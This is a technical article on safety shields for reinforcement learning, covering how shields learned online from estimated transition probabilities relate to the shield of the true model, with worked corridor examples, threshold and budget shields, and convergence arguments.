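# Convergence of Safety Shields Learned Online to the Shield of the True Model

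## What is a shield, and how can it be learned while the agent acts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Over many steps, the agent tries to find the behaviour that yields the most reward. Its mistakes while learning can cause damage on a road or a factory floor. A shield is a separate component that, at every step, blocks the actions that could break a stated safety requirement, so the agent explores only the remaining actions.

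Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing the correct behaviour of running systems. Their two criteria for a shield are correctness (no run under the shield violates the requirement) and minimum interference (the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety). One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

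They computed this shield before learning began, from a model of the tank that they supplied themselves. Its guarantee depends on that model. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent away from it. In most applications of reinforcement learning, nobody has a correct model at the start. An obvious remedy is to estimate one from the agent's experience and recompute the shield as the data come in. The question is then whether this learned shield eventually allows exactly what a shield computed from the true dynamics would allow.

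### States, pairs and requirements

The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on s and a. The model also includes rewards, but they have no bearing on safety. A pair is a state together with an action available in it, and its support is the set of next states it can lead to with positive probability. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be randomized and may depend on the past.

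In its simplest form, a shield is a set of allowed state-action pairs. It can give the agent the list of actions allowed in the current state before the agent chooses, which Koenighofer and colleagues call pre-shielding, or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it, which they call post-shielding. The difference affects how well the agent learns, but not which pairs count as safe.

The simplest safety requirement is a list of unsafe states. Some requirements also refer to the past, like the rule that the valve stays open for three seconds, and researchers write these as formulas of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety formula in the usual way, as one for which every violating sequence starts with a bad prefix, a finite beginning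 whose every continuation violates the formula. A finite automaton can read the run step by step and enter an accepting state exactly when the run so far is a bad prefix. Pairing each state of the environment with the current state of the automaton gives a larger Markov decision process, the product. Breaking the formula then means entering one of a fixed set of states in the product, so the theory only needs to handle lists of unsafe states.

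Qualitative safety requires that the agent never reach an unsafe state. Probabilistic safety requires only that the probability of reaching one stay below a set limit. For either requirement, the true shield is the most permissive shield of the stated kind computable from the true transition probabilities.

As an example, suppose a robot has four possible locations: a base B, a corridor C, an island I and a pit P. In B the robot can stay or walk to C. In C it can go back to B, cross, or jump. Crossing ends on the island with probability 0.99 and in the pit with probability 0.01. For jumping, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. On the island the robot can only stay. The pit is unsafe, and the robot cannot leave it.

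### The qualitative shield

A backward computation yields the true shield for qualitative safety. It starts from the unsafe states and works towards everything that could lead to them:

1. Remove every unsafe state.
2. Remove every pair whose support contains a removed state.
3. Remove every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round removes nothing.

The pairs that remain are the allowed pairs. Each leads only to remaining states, and every remaining state has at least one allowed action, so an agent that starts in a remaining state can avoid unsafe states forever. The procedure removes a pair only if some sequence of possible environment moves could then lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as a game between the environment and the agent, and note that it takes time linear in the size of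 the graph. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) state the result in terms of policies in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The qualitative shield makes every policy safe and leaves policies that were already safe unchanged.

In the corridor, the first step removes P. The second removes cross and jump, since both may end in P. The action back is still allowed in C, so the third step removes nothing, and the next round changes nothing. The true shield therefore allows stay and walk in B, back in C, and stay in I. If there were no way back, C would have no actions left and the third step would remove it. The next round would then remove walk, and the robot could only stay at its base.

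The computation uses only the supports, not the numbers 0.99 and 0.95, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a fall would block cross. The robot never reaches the island, so if the reward is there, the robot never earns it.

### A shield with a risk limit

To tolerate small risks, a shield needs the probability of staying safe after each pair. Write V(s) for the highest probability of avoiding unsafe states that any policy can achieve from s, and Q(s, a) for the same probability when the agent first takes a in s. Then V is 0 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

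Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the actions a in s.

The robot can stay in B or on the island for ever, so V(B) = V(I) = 1. From C it can go back, so V(C) = 1 as well. For the other two actions the sum gives

Q(C, cross) = 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 0 = 0.99 and Q(C, jump) = 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95.

Many papers consider risk over only the next h steps, because even a tiny recurring risk becomes a near certainty in a long enough run. In the corridor, every horizon h of at least one step gives the same values.

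A shield with a risk limit of 5% per action compares these values with 0.95. It allows cross, which carries a risk of 1%. The risk of jump is exactly 5%, and published definitions differ on whether to allow it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows a pair whose safety probability is at least one minus the limit, so jump is allowed. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) requires a safety probability strictly greater than one minus the limit, so jump is blocked.

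| Pair | Next states | Probability of staying safe | Qualitative true shield | True shield with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, stay | B | 1 | allows | allows |
| B, walk | C | 1 | allows | allows |
| C, back | B | 1 | allows | allows |
| C, cross | I (0.99), P (0.01) | 0.99 | blocks | allows |
| C, jump | I (0.95), P (0.05) | 0.95 | blocks | on the limit: allows under "at least", blocks under "more than" |
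| I, stay | I | 1 | allows | allows |

Instead of using a fixed limit, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compared each action with the safest one available. Their shield blocks an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, exceeds the smallest risk in that state. They designed this rule for states where every action is dangerous and a fixed limit would leave the agent nothing to do. In the corridor, going back carries no risk, so any δ above zero blocks both cross and jump, and the result is the qualitative shield again. Brorholt and colleagues keep the fixed limit and add a fallback for hopeless states, where the shield allows every action whose safety is within a small margin κ of the best. The robot never needs the fallback outside the pit.

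All these rules limit the risk of each action, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. They do not limit the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield is both safe and maximally permissive with respect to that risk.

### Learning the model along the way

If the probabilities in the table are unknown, one could gather data first and compute the shield afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this with samples from earlier runs or a simulator, and Galesloot and colleagues with a fixed dataset. But nothing protected the agent that collected the data.

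The alternative is to learn and shield at the same time. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) did this for traffic lights in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*. They updated estimates of the transition probabilities during operation and computed a new shield at regular intervals, but their shield minimised a running cost and did not enforce a limit on the probability of harm. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, started without a model. They inferred an automaton from the agent's past runs, treated situations as the same when long enough stretches of experience matched, and rebuilt the shield as the automaton grew. The shield allowed actions that the agent had never tried, because blocking them would have stopped the exploration needed for learning.

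Brorholt and colleagues put the pieces together for probabilistic safety. Their loop has four parts:

1. **Act.** The agent takes a step in the real environment, usually the best action that the current shield allows.
2. **Count.** A table records how often each pair has led to each next state.
3. **Re-estimate.** After a set number of episodes, 1,000 by default, the counts give a new model.
4. **Recompute.** A model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities exactly, derives a new shield from the new model, and the agent continues under it.

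The learned shield is the shield from the latest round. A certified pair is one that the learned shield allows because the pair is safe enough under the current model.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the graph of the process is known in advance, meaning the support of every pair but not the probabilities. The qualitative shield then needs no learning, because the backward computation can run before the first step. Without the graph, counts alone cannot rule out a transition that has not been observed. A robot that crosses a bridge 100 times, with a 1% chance of falling each time, has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, of never falling, and its record then looks the same as that of a robot on a safe bridge. More crossings make this less likely, but they cannot exclude a still smaller chance of falling unless one knows a lower bound on every nonzero probability.

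Estimated probabilities carry errors, and an interval model records them. It is a Markov decision process in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval, so it stands for a whole family of ordinary models. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two readings of such a family. The pessimistic reading assumes that the true probabilities are the worst that the intervals permit, and the optimistic reading assumes that they are the best. A pessimistic shield computes every safety probability from the first reading, an optimistic shield from the second. (Heck and colleagues also write of optimistic and pessimistic shields, but there the model is exact, and the assumption concerns how the agent would behave on paths it did not take.)

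If the robot in the corridor has crossed 200 times over many episodes and fallen twice, the estimated probability of a fall is 0.01. Galesloot and colleagues set the half-width of the interval around this estimate with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. The half-width is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of trials and δ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true probability. With δ = 0.01 and n = 200, the half-width is about 0.115, and the interval runs from just above 0 to 0.125. At the upper end, crossing is safe with probability 0.875, below the required 0.95, so the pessimistic shield blocks it. At the lower end, crossing is safe with probability close to 1, so the optimistic shield allows it. After 2,000 crossings with 20 falls, the half-width is 0.036. The worst-case probability of a safe crossing is then about 0.954, so both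 shields allow it.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that the worst-case safety probability never exceeds the true one as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. Leaving the fallback aside, a pessimistic shield then allows only pairs that the true shield also allows. By the reverse argument, an optimistic shield allows every pair that the true shield allows and perhaps others. The true shield therefore lies between the two, and data can help only by narrowing the gap between them.

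A learned shield converges if its set of allowed pairs eventually equals the true shield's and never changes again. Because the data are random, a theorem can guarantee this only with probability one, or with a stated confidence by a stated time. Accurate estimates are not enough for convergence when, as with jumping, the true risk is exactly at the 0.05 threshold. Any interval around that risk, however narrow, includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the pessimistic shield keeps blocking jump while the optimistic one keeps allowing it. Whether the set stops changing also matters for the agent's own learning. Alshiekh and colleagues showed that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges under a shield, but their proof treats the shield and environment together as one fixed process, so it does not cover a shield that keeps changing.

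The loop also does not lead to convergence by itself, because the shield influences which data the agent collects. Before the first crossing, the interval for the probability of a fall runs from nearly 0 to 1, so a pessimistic shield blocks the cross action. If the robot takes only allowed actions, it never crosses, the count stays at zero, and every later shield blocks the action too, although the true shield with the 5% limit allows it. Brorholt and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice: their shield did not distinguish actions that the data had shown to be risky from actions with hardly any data. They let the agent's occasional random moves, 5% of its steps in their experiments, bypass the shield. This provides the missing data, but it means that the agent takes some unshielded steps during learning.

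## Does the true model have one most permissive shield to converge to?

Even if an agent had explored enough to know every transition probability exactly, its learned shield could converge only if those probabilities determined a unique most permissive shield. A short proof shows that such a shield exists for qualitative safety, but there is none in general for a limit on the probability of harm over a whole run. Researchers therefore use substitute targets for such limits, and "convergence" means something different for each.

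### The largest safe set

A set of state-action pairs is safe if no pair in it starts in an unsafe state or can lead to one. It is closed if every state its pairs can lead to has at least one action in the set. If an agent starts in a state covered by a safe and closed set and takes only pairs from that set, it always has an allowed action and never reaches an unsafe state.

The union of two closed and safe sets, X and Y, is also closed and safe. Any pair in the union comes from X or Y. If it comes from X, its support contains no unsafe state, because X is safe, and every state in its support has an action in X, because X is closed. That action is also in the union. The same reasoning covers pairs from Y and extends to any number of sets. The union of all closed and safe sets is therefore closed and safe, and it contains every other such set, so there is exactly one largest set.

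In the corridor, each of these three sets is closed and safe on its own: staying in B, walking from B together with going back from C, and staying on the island. Their union is the four pairs that the qualitative shield allows.

The backward computation arrives at the same set, because it never removes a pair that belongs to a closed and safe set X. To remove a first pair from X, it would need a state in that pair's support that is unsafe or has no actions left. But every state in the support is safe because X is safe, and still has an action because X is closed and nothing has been removed from it yet. The pairs left at the end form a closed and safe set that contains every such X, so it is the largest one.

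Closed and safe sets also explain why the qualitative shield leaves safe policies unchanged, even those that randomize or use memory. If a policy never reaches an unsafe state, the pairs it takes with positive probability form a closed and safe set. This is because the policy reaches each state in the support of such a pair with positive probability, so that state is not unsafe, and the policy takes some action there. The pairs therefore all lie in the largest closed and safe set.

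Like the backward computation, this argument uses only the supports, so a learner that knows the graph has the exact shield from the start, and no later data can change it. Alshiekh and colleagues computed their water-tank shield this way, from a 602-state game that combined the safety rules with the possible flows and contained no probabilities.

But the graph has to be exact. Alshiekh and colleagues prove minimum interference only relative to their model. For each blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and in which the action makes a violation possible, whatever the agent does next. The action may still be safe in the real environment. If the assumed graph contains transitions that never occur, the shield may block pairs that the true shield allows, and if the graph lacks a real transition, the shield may allow a pair that leads to harm.

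### Why a limit on total risk breaks the argument

Merging X and Y works because an agent can switch between them at any time and stay safe. But when the risk limit is positive, risks that were acceptable separately can add up to more than the limit if the agent switches. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

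They define a shield broadly. At each step, it receives the full history and the agent's proposed probability distribution over actions, and it returns either that distribution or a replacement. A safe shield keeps the total probability of harm within the limit for every policy. A maximally permissive shield does not change any policy that already meets the limit.

Their counterexample for a limit of 0.5 has two branches. The agent's only action in the starting state leads left or right, with probability 0.5 each. On either side the agent can wait, which is harmless, or jump, which always ends in the bad state. (The names are new here; the original uses Greek letters.) There are four policies without randomization:

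| On the left | On the right | Total risk | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 0 | yes |
| jump | wait | 0.5 | yes |
| wait | jump | 0.5 | yes |
| jump | jump | 1 | no |

A maximally permissive shield must allow a jump on the left and a jump on the right, because a policy that jumps on only one side is safe. But when the agent arrives on the right, its history is the same whether it would have waited or jumped on the left. A shield that allows the right jump in one case therefore allows it in the other, so it also allows the policy that jumps on both sides, which has a risk of 1. Blocking either jump makes the shield safe but interferes with a safe policy.

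Heck and colleagues cover other limits by adjusting the probabilities at the start. For a limit ν, let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The construction works if the agent enters the two-branch example with probability 2x, ends in the bad state at once with probability ν − x, and otherwise ends somewhere harmless. If r is the risk inside the example, the total risk is ν − x + 2x·r. This is at most ν exactly when r is at most 0.5, the case already settled.

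These shields may already use the whole history, so more memory would not help. They lack information about a path the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues also show that a shield allowing two policies must allow every mixture that follows one on some histories and the other on the rest. A mixture of safe policies is always safe when the limit is zero, which is why the union argument works, but it may be unsafe when the limit is positive.

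### Saturated shields

Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more. They prove that every model has at least one saturated shield, even if no safe shield can allow every safe policy.

The two-branch example has infinitely many maximally permissive shields. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow jumping with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. The riskiest policy it allows has risk 0.5·p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5, which is exactly the limit, so raising either cap would exceed the limit. With p = 1, the agent may jump freely on the left and never on the right. With p = 0, the reverse holds. Neither of these two shields is more permissive than the other, because each allows a policy that the other blocks.

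Two cruder shields from the same paper bound the saturated shields from above and below. One computes risk as if the agent acted as safely as possible on all paths it did not take. It allows everything that any saturated shield allows, but in the example it lets the agent jump on both sides. The other computes risk as if the agent acted as dangerously as possible on those paths. It is safe, and every saturated shield allows at least as much, but in the example it blocks even the slightest chance of a jump.

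Heck and colleagues also give a procedure for building up a saturated shield step by step:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions in each state.
2. Take the next entry from a log of the agent's behaviour, which consists of a history and the choice the agent proposed there.
3. Compute the highest total risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed this choice.
4. Keep the choice if that risk is within the limit. Otherwise reject it, and return to step 2.

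The result depends on the order of the log. If a jump on the left comes first, the procedure accepts it and later rejects the jump on the right, which it would have accepted in the opposite order. After any finite log, the shield agrees with some saturated shield on every entry, but it may need infinitely many entries to become saturated itself.

The procedure can also run while the agent acts, as long as it updates the shield only between episodes. Updating at every step would be unsafe. Suppose two runs start from the same shield, and one goes left while the other goes right. The shield would accept the jump on the left in the first run and the jump on the right in the second. Each update would look safe when checked alone, but the agent would jump whichever way it went, so the total risk would be 1.

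The gain over qualitative shielding can be large. In one test by Heck and colleagues, an agent that ignored safety moved through a 15-cell grid with slippery floors and a pit. With a total risk limit of 0.2, the qualitative shield let through 2% of the agent's choices, and the shield that grew between episodes let through 94%. For an agent acting at random in a model of drone deliveries, both shields let through 72%. The procedure generalizes poorly because it accepts choices only for particular histories, and a random agent probably repeats few histories.

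All this assumes an exact model. Even then, two agents in the same environment can end up with different saturated shields because they had their experiences in a different order, and neither shield is wrong. A learner that also had to estimate the model would have no single saturated shield to converge to.

### A limit on each action

One way to make the target unique again is to limit the risk of each action separately instead of limiting total risk. The corridor's shield with a 5% limit is one such threshold shield. The true probabilities determine every Q(s, a), so each combination of risk limit θ and horizon gives exactly one set of allowed state-action pairs. The shield needs no memory. Brorholt and colleagues chose this form because it is tractable, but they note that it ignores the risk the agent has already taken.

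The accumulated risk can be large. If the corridor had an extra action that let the robot walk safely back from the island to C, crossing would still have a safety probability of 0.99, so a threshold shield with a 5% limit would allow it every time. A robot that tried to cross 100 times would fall with a probability of about 63%. The shield can also be too strict. In the two-branch example with θ = 0.5, each jump has a safety probability of 0, so the shield blocks both, although a policy that jumps on only one side would keep the total risk within 0.5.

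The shield also depends on the horizon. Brorholt and colleagues tested an agent that chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a 5% limit and horizons of 6 to 75 steps, the learned policies ended in an unsafe state in 40.1% of runs, the same rate as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the rate fell to zero. A shield with a short horizon doesn't account for danger further ahead, and once the danger is within range, the agent can no longer change roads. A learned shield could therefore match the true threshold shield for 75 steps exactly and still allow the dangerous road.

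Shields that compare each action with the safest one are also unique and memoryless, but small differences in the formula change the target. Jansen and colleagues compare risks. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents their shield using safety probabilities instead, so an action passes if its probability of avoiding harm is at least λ times the best available. In the corridor, this version with λ = 0.97 allows crossing and blocks jumping, whereas the original rule blocks both for any δ above zero.

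Heck and colleagues show that the original rule can also be too lenient. If the safest action in a state already carries a risk equal to the total limit, the rule may still allow another action with a somewhat higher risk. If the agent takes that action, the total risk exceeds the limit however cautiously it acts afterwards.

### A budget for the whole run

Another substitute keeps the limit on total risk but requires more information from the agent. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) attaches a budget q to the current state. This budget is the highest probability of harm that the agent may still incur from that point on, and it starts at the overall limit p.

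At each step the agent chooses a probability x(a) for each action a. It also declares in advance a budget v(s′) for each state s′ that may come next. The shield accepts this if two conditions hold:

1. Each v(s′) is at least β(s′), the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from s′. For an unsafe state, β is 1.
2. The expected next budget is no larger than the current one: Σ x(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ q, where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′.

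If the environment moves to s′, the agent continues from there with the budget v(s′).

These conditions are enough to keep the probability of harm from exceeding the initial budget p, no matter how long a run lasts. Suppose each run stops when it first reaches an unsafe state. The budget is 1 in unsafe states and never negative elsewhere, so the expected budget at any time is at least the probability that harm has occurred by then. The second condition prevents the expected budget from rising above p.

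In the corridor with the return path, suppose the robot is in C with a budget of 5%. Crossing leads to the pit with probability 0.01, and the budget there must be 1. The budget v on the island must then satisfy 0.01 + 0.99·v ≤ 0.05, so the robot can keep at most 4.04%. Walking back to C uses none of the budget. Four more successful crossings reduce it to 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% and 0.10%. Crossing a sixth time with certainty would need 1%, so the shield blocks it, but the robot may still cross with a probability of about 10%, which uses up the remaining budget. The risk over the whole run is 5%, whereas the threshold shield would let the robot keep crossing.

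The budget shield can also allow every safe policy if β is exact. The agent only needs to declare, for each possible next state, its own policy's risk from that state. This risk is never below β, and its expected value equals the policy's current risk, so both conditions hold.

This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, as the two-branch example shows. With a starting budget of 0.5, the agent must declare budgets for left and right that add up to at most 1. It declares 1 and 0 to jump on the left and wait on the right, or 0 and 1 to do the opposite. Jumping on both sides would need a budget of 1 for each, which the shield rejects. The agent's budget on the right therefore depends on what it planned for the left, which is the information that was missing from its history. Declaring p and 1 − p gives the agent the same freedom as the saturated shield with those caps, so in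 effect the agent chooses a saturated shield before it knows which branch it will enter.

The theorem of Heck and colleagues applies to shields that must recognize a safe policy from its history and proposed actions alone. Budget shields also require a declaration, and the same policy can pass with one declaration and fail with another. The formal optimality results compare returns (the average total reward a policy earns, usually with later rewards counting for less), not the sets of policies that shields leave unchanged. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) prove that with exact β, the best policy under the shield earns as much as the best safe policy in the original model. If the shield uses an overestimate of β, the return approaches this optimum as the estimate improves, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below p. Otherwise, even a small overestimate can put the estimated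 lowest achievable risk above p, leaving the construction with no valid starting budget.

The 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extends the construction to uncertain models, such as interval models. The agent still declares budgets, but the shield evaluates each action using the highest expected next budget across the models in the set. If the true model is in the set, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the true risk within p.

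Their optimality theorem covers policies that are safe under every model in the set. For each such policy, some policy under the shield earns at least as much, up to a small loss, whichever model in the set is true. If e is the largest error in β and m is the difference between p and the estimated lowest risk at the start, the loss is proportional to e/(e + m). An error of 0.001 with a margin of 0.04 therefore gives a factor of about 0.024. With exact worst-case values the loss is zero. A policy that is safe in the true model but not in the worst model of the set has no such guarantee until more data shrink the set.

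With a budget shield, the agent has to learn which budgets to declare as well as how to act, and each state is paired with a real number. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this larger problem can slow down learning.

### What convergence means for each target

A threshold shield makes a yes-or-no decision about each of finitely many pairs. Small estimation errors do not change any decision unless a pair lies exactly at the threshold, so a learned shield can match the true one exactly after finitely many steps. A budget shield has no such margin, so the learned shield differs slightly from the true one as long as the learner's interval has any width. For example, if the learner's worst-case estimate for a fall in the corridor is 0.011 instead of 0.01, the first crossing leaves at most 3.94% of budget instead of 4.04%. The difference may reduce reward very little, so comparing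 returns is more useful than comparing the shields themselves.

| Target | What the true model fixes | What convergence means |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative shield | one set of pairs, from the graph alone | the learned set equals the true set |
| Threshold shield | one set of pairs for each limit and horizon | the learned set equals the true set |
| Saturated shield | usually many shields | the shield agrees with one of them on more and more of the logged choices |
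| Budget shield | one rule for accepting actions and budgets | the best return under the learned shield approaches the best safe return |

Results for the qualitative and threshold shields address trying every action repeatedly, how many visits a pair needs, and safe pairs that a pessimistic learner never certifies. These results can show that two sets are equal or identify the missing pairs. For learned budget shields, the available guarantee bounds the loss of return.

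## If every action is tried again and again, does the learned shield become exact?

Brorholt and colleagues state that their estimates converge to the true transition probabilities if the agent visits every transition infinitely often. Even then, the learned shield equals the true one only once the remaining errors are too small to change any decision, and for some risk limits that never happens.

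### Three ways to estimate the probabilities

Suppose the agent has tried a given state-action pair N times, and k of those tries led to a particular next state. The next state depends only on the pair, so the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. By the law of large numbers, the observed frequency k/N converges to the true probability, with probability one, as N grows without limit. An estimator also converges to the true probability if its distance from k/N shrinks to zero. That distance shrinks to zero for all three estimators that Suilen and colleagues tested and that Brorholt and colleagues later used for shields.

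One of them gives a single number for each probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In effect, it adds imaginary observations of every possible next state to the real ones. Both groups add nine of each, so for a pair with two possible next states the estimate is (k + 9)/(N + 18). An untried pair starts at one half for each outcome. After 200 crossings of the corridor with two falls, the estimated risk is 11/218, or 5.05%, so a shield with a 5% limit still blocks crossing, although only 1% of the crossings ended in a fall. The imaginary observations move the estimate by at most 9/(N + 18), which approaches zero as N grows.

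Another estimator puts the Hoeffding interval from the corridor example around each estimate. Brorholt and colleagues divide the accepted error probability equally among all uncertain transitions to cover the whole model at once. The half-width is proportional to 1/√N, so both ends converge. (The formula in their paper lacks the square root that Hoeffding's inequality requires; Suilen and colleagues include it.) The inequality applies to an interval centred on k/N, whereas both papers centre theirs on the MAP estimate. The difference does not matter in the limit, but at small counts the stated confidence does not follow from the inequality.

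Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, computed from the exact distribution of the counts. It is much narrower when the true probability is close to 0 or 1, as the risks relevant to a shield usually are.

The third estimator, linearly updating intervals, starts from a prior interval and a prior strength, which is the number of observations that the prior counts for. If the new data agree with the current interval, each end moves to a weighted average:

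new end = (n · old end + k)/(n + N),

where n is the strength, and N is then added to n. Suilen and colleagues start with the interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and two strengths, 5 and 10. They use the larger one when the data agree with the interval. When an observed frequency falls outside it, they use the smaller one, so that surprising data count for more. Either way, the weight of the prior fades and both ends approach k/N.

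The table shows each method applied to the corridor, where the true risk of crossing is 0.01. The confidence intervals are centred on the observed frequency and have an error probability of 0.01.

| Estimator | Estimated risk after 200 crossings, 2 falls | After 2,000 crossings, 20 falls | Crossing allowed with a 5% limit, judged by the upper end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.0505 | 0.014 | no, then yes |
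| Hoeffding interval | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.046 | no, then yes |
| Clopper–Pearson interval | 0.0005 to 0.046 | 0.005 to 0.017 | yes both times |
| Linearly updating interval | 0.010 to 0.057 | 0.010 to 0.015 | no, then yes |

The linearly updating interval becomes very narrow, but *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) points out that a model learned this way is not guaranteed to include the true one. With a strength of 10, the width of the interval is about 10/N, while the random error of k/N is of the order of 1/√N, which is larger once N is large. The upper end lies below the true risk p whenever the number of falls is more than about 10(1 − p) below its expected value. For crossing, the chance of this is about 1% after 2,000 crossings and about a quarter after 20,000. The interval still converges to the true probability, but it often lies entirely below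 it.

Suilen and colleagues also describe a variant for environments that change, in which the strength stops growing at a fixed cap. The cap slows convergence but speeds up adaptation. If the updates also come in batches of limited size, new data always carry some minimum weight, so the interval keeps fluctuating even in an environment that never changes.

### From an accurate model to an exact shield

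Now suppose the model is nearly right. The total-variation error for a pair is half the sum of the absolute errors in its transition probabilities, which equals the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. For example, if the learned model gives crossing a risk of 0.03 instead of 0.01, the error is 0.02. Let η be the largest total-variation error over all pairs.

Take a shield with horizon h, and let Vₙ and Qₙ be the safety probabilities V and Q counted over only the next n steps. A hat marks the value in the learned model. The error then splits into two sums over the next states s′:

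Q̂ₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, a) = Σ (P̂ − P) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) + Σ P̂ · (V̂ₙ₋₁(s′) − Vₙ₋₁(s′)).

The sum on the left is the effect of the wrong probabilities at this step, and it is at most η in size because Vₙ₋₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum on the right is an average of the errors with one step fewer to go, so it is no larger than the largest of them. Choosing the best action cannot increase the error, since two lists of numbers that differ by at most x everywhere have maxima that differ by at most x. With no steps left, the error is zero because both models agree on which states are safe. Each step adds at most η, so after h steps the error is at most hη.

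*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a slightly sharper bound. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a policy's predicted return when the model is slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr track the probability mass on which the two models agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − η of it, so at least (1 − η)ʰ is left after h steps, and no safety probability can be off by more than 1 − (1 − η)ʰ. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a chain of states in which the error is exactly this large. The two bounds are nearly equal for small errors. With η = 0.0005 and h = 100, they are 0.05 and 0.049. The horizon must be finite, because over an unlimited one even a tiny error in the model can change a safety probability completely.

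The gap is the smallest distance between any pair's true safety probability and the threshold. If hη is smaller than the gap, no pair's estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so the learned shield equals the true shield. If the gap is positive and every pair is visited infinitely often, then with probability one the estimates converge and η eventually stays below gap/h, so the learned shield is wrong only finitely many times.

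With a limit of 4% in the corridor, the threshold is 0.96. Crossing has a safety probability of 0.99 and jumping 0.95, so jumping is the pair closest to the threshold, with a gap of 0.01. For a horizon of one step, η must be below 0.01. For ten steps, the bound requires η to be below 0.001, although staying below 0.01 would still be enough here because the robot takes the risk only once before it reaches the island or the pit. Errors add up over the whole horizon only if they recur, for example on a road where the agent may slip at every step.

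For an interval model, the same argument applies to every model in the family. If they are all within η of the true model and hη is below the gap, the pessimistic and optimistic shields both equal the true shield. The learner also has a way to confirm that its shield is exact when the gap is unknown. As long as the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true shield lies between the pessimistic and optimistic shields, so when those two agree, both are exact.

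In hopeless states, Brorholt and colleagues use a fallback that compares each action's safety probability with the best action's minus a margin κ. Both sides of the comparison can be wrong by hη, so the fallback also requires 2hη to be smaller than the distance between any action's true safety probability and the true cut-off in such a state.

Budget shields do not depend on a gap in this way. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the loss in discounted return by considering a policy that behaves like the best safe one for T steps and then switches to a very cautious one. One term in their bound is

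(Tη + e)/(m + Tη + e),

where e is the largest error in the estimated lowest achievable risks, and m is the margin by which some policy stays below the risk limit in every model of the learned set. The errors enter through Tη, just as they enter the threshold shield through hη, but here they reduce the guaranteed return gradually instead of reversing a decision. The term goes to zero with the errors if m stays above some positive value.

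### A risk exactly on the limit

Jumping in the corridor has a risk of exactly 5%. If the limit is also 5%, the gap is zero, so the argument above fails for any positive error.

Suppose the robot jumps again and again, with a reset after each attempt, and each jump has a 5% chance of ending in a fall. After N jumps, the number of falls minus its expected value, 0.05N, is a random walk without drift. The law of the iterated logarithm, which *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) uses to find the narrowest possible valid intervals, implies that deviations of order √(N log log N) keep recurring in both directions. The observed frequency of falls is therefore infinitely often above 5% and infinitely often below it. Although the frequency converges to 5%, a shield that compares it with 5% never stops switching between allowing and blocking the jump.

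The imaginary observations in the MAP estimate do not help for long. The estimate is at or below 5% only if there have been at least 8.1 fewer falls than expected. The chance of this is about 35% after 10,000 jumps and 48% after a million, and it approaches one half. A pessimistic shield based on linearly updating intervals behaves similarly. It allows jumping when there have been about 9.5 fewer falls than expected, and the chance of this is about 33% after 10,000 jumps.

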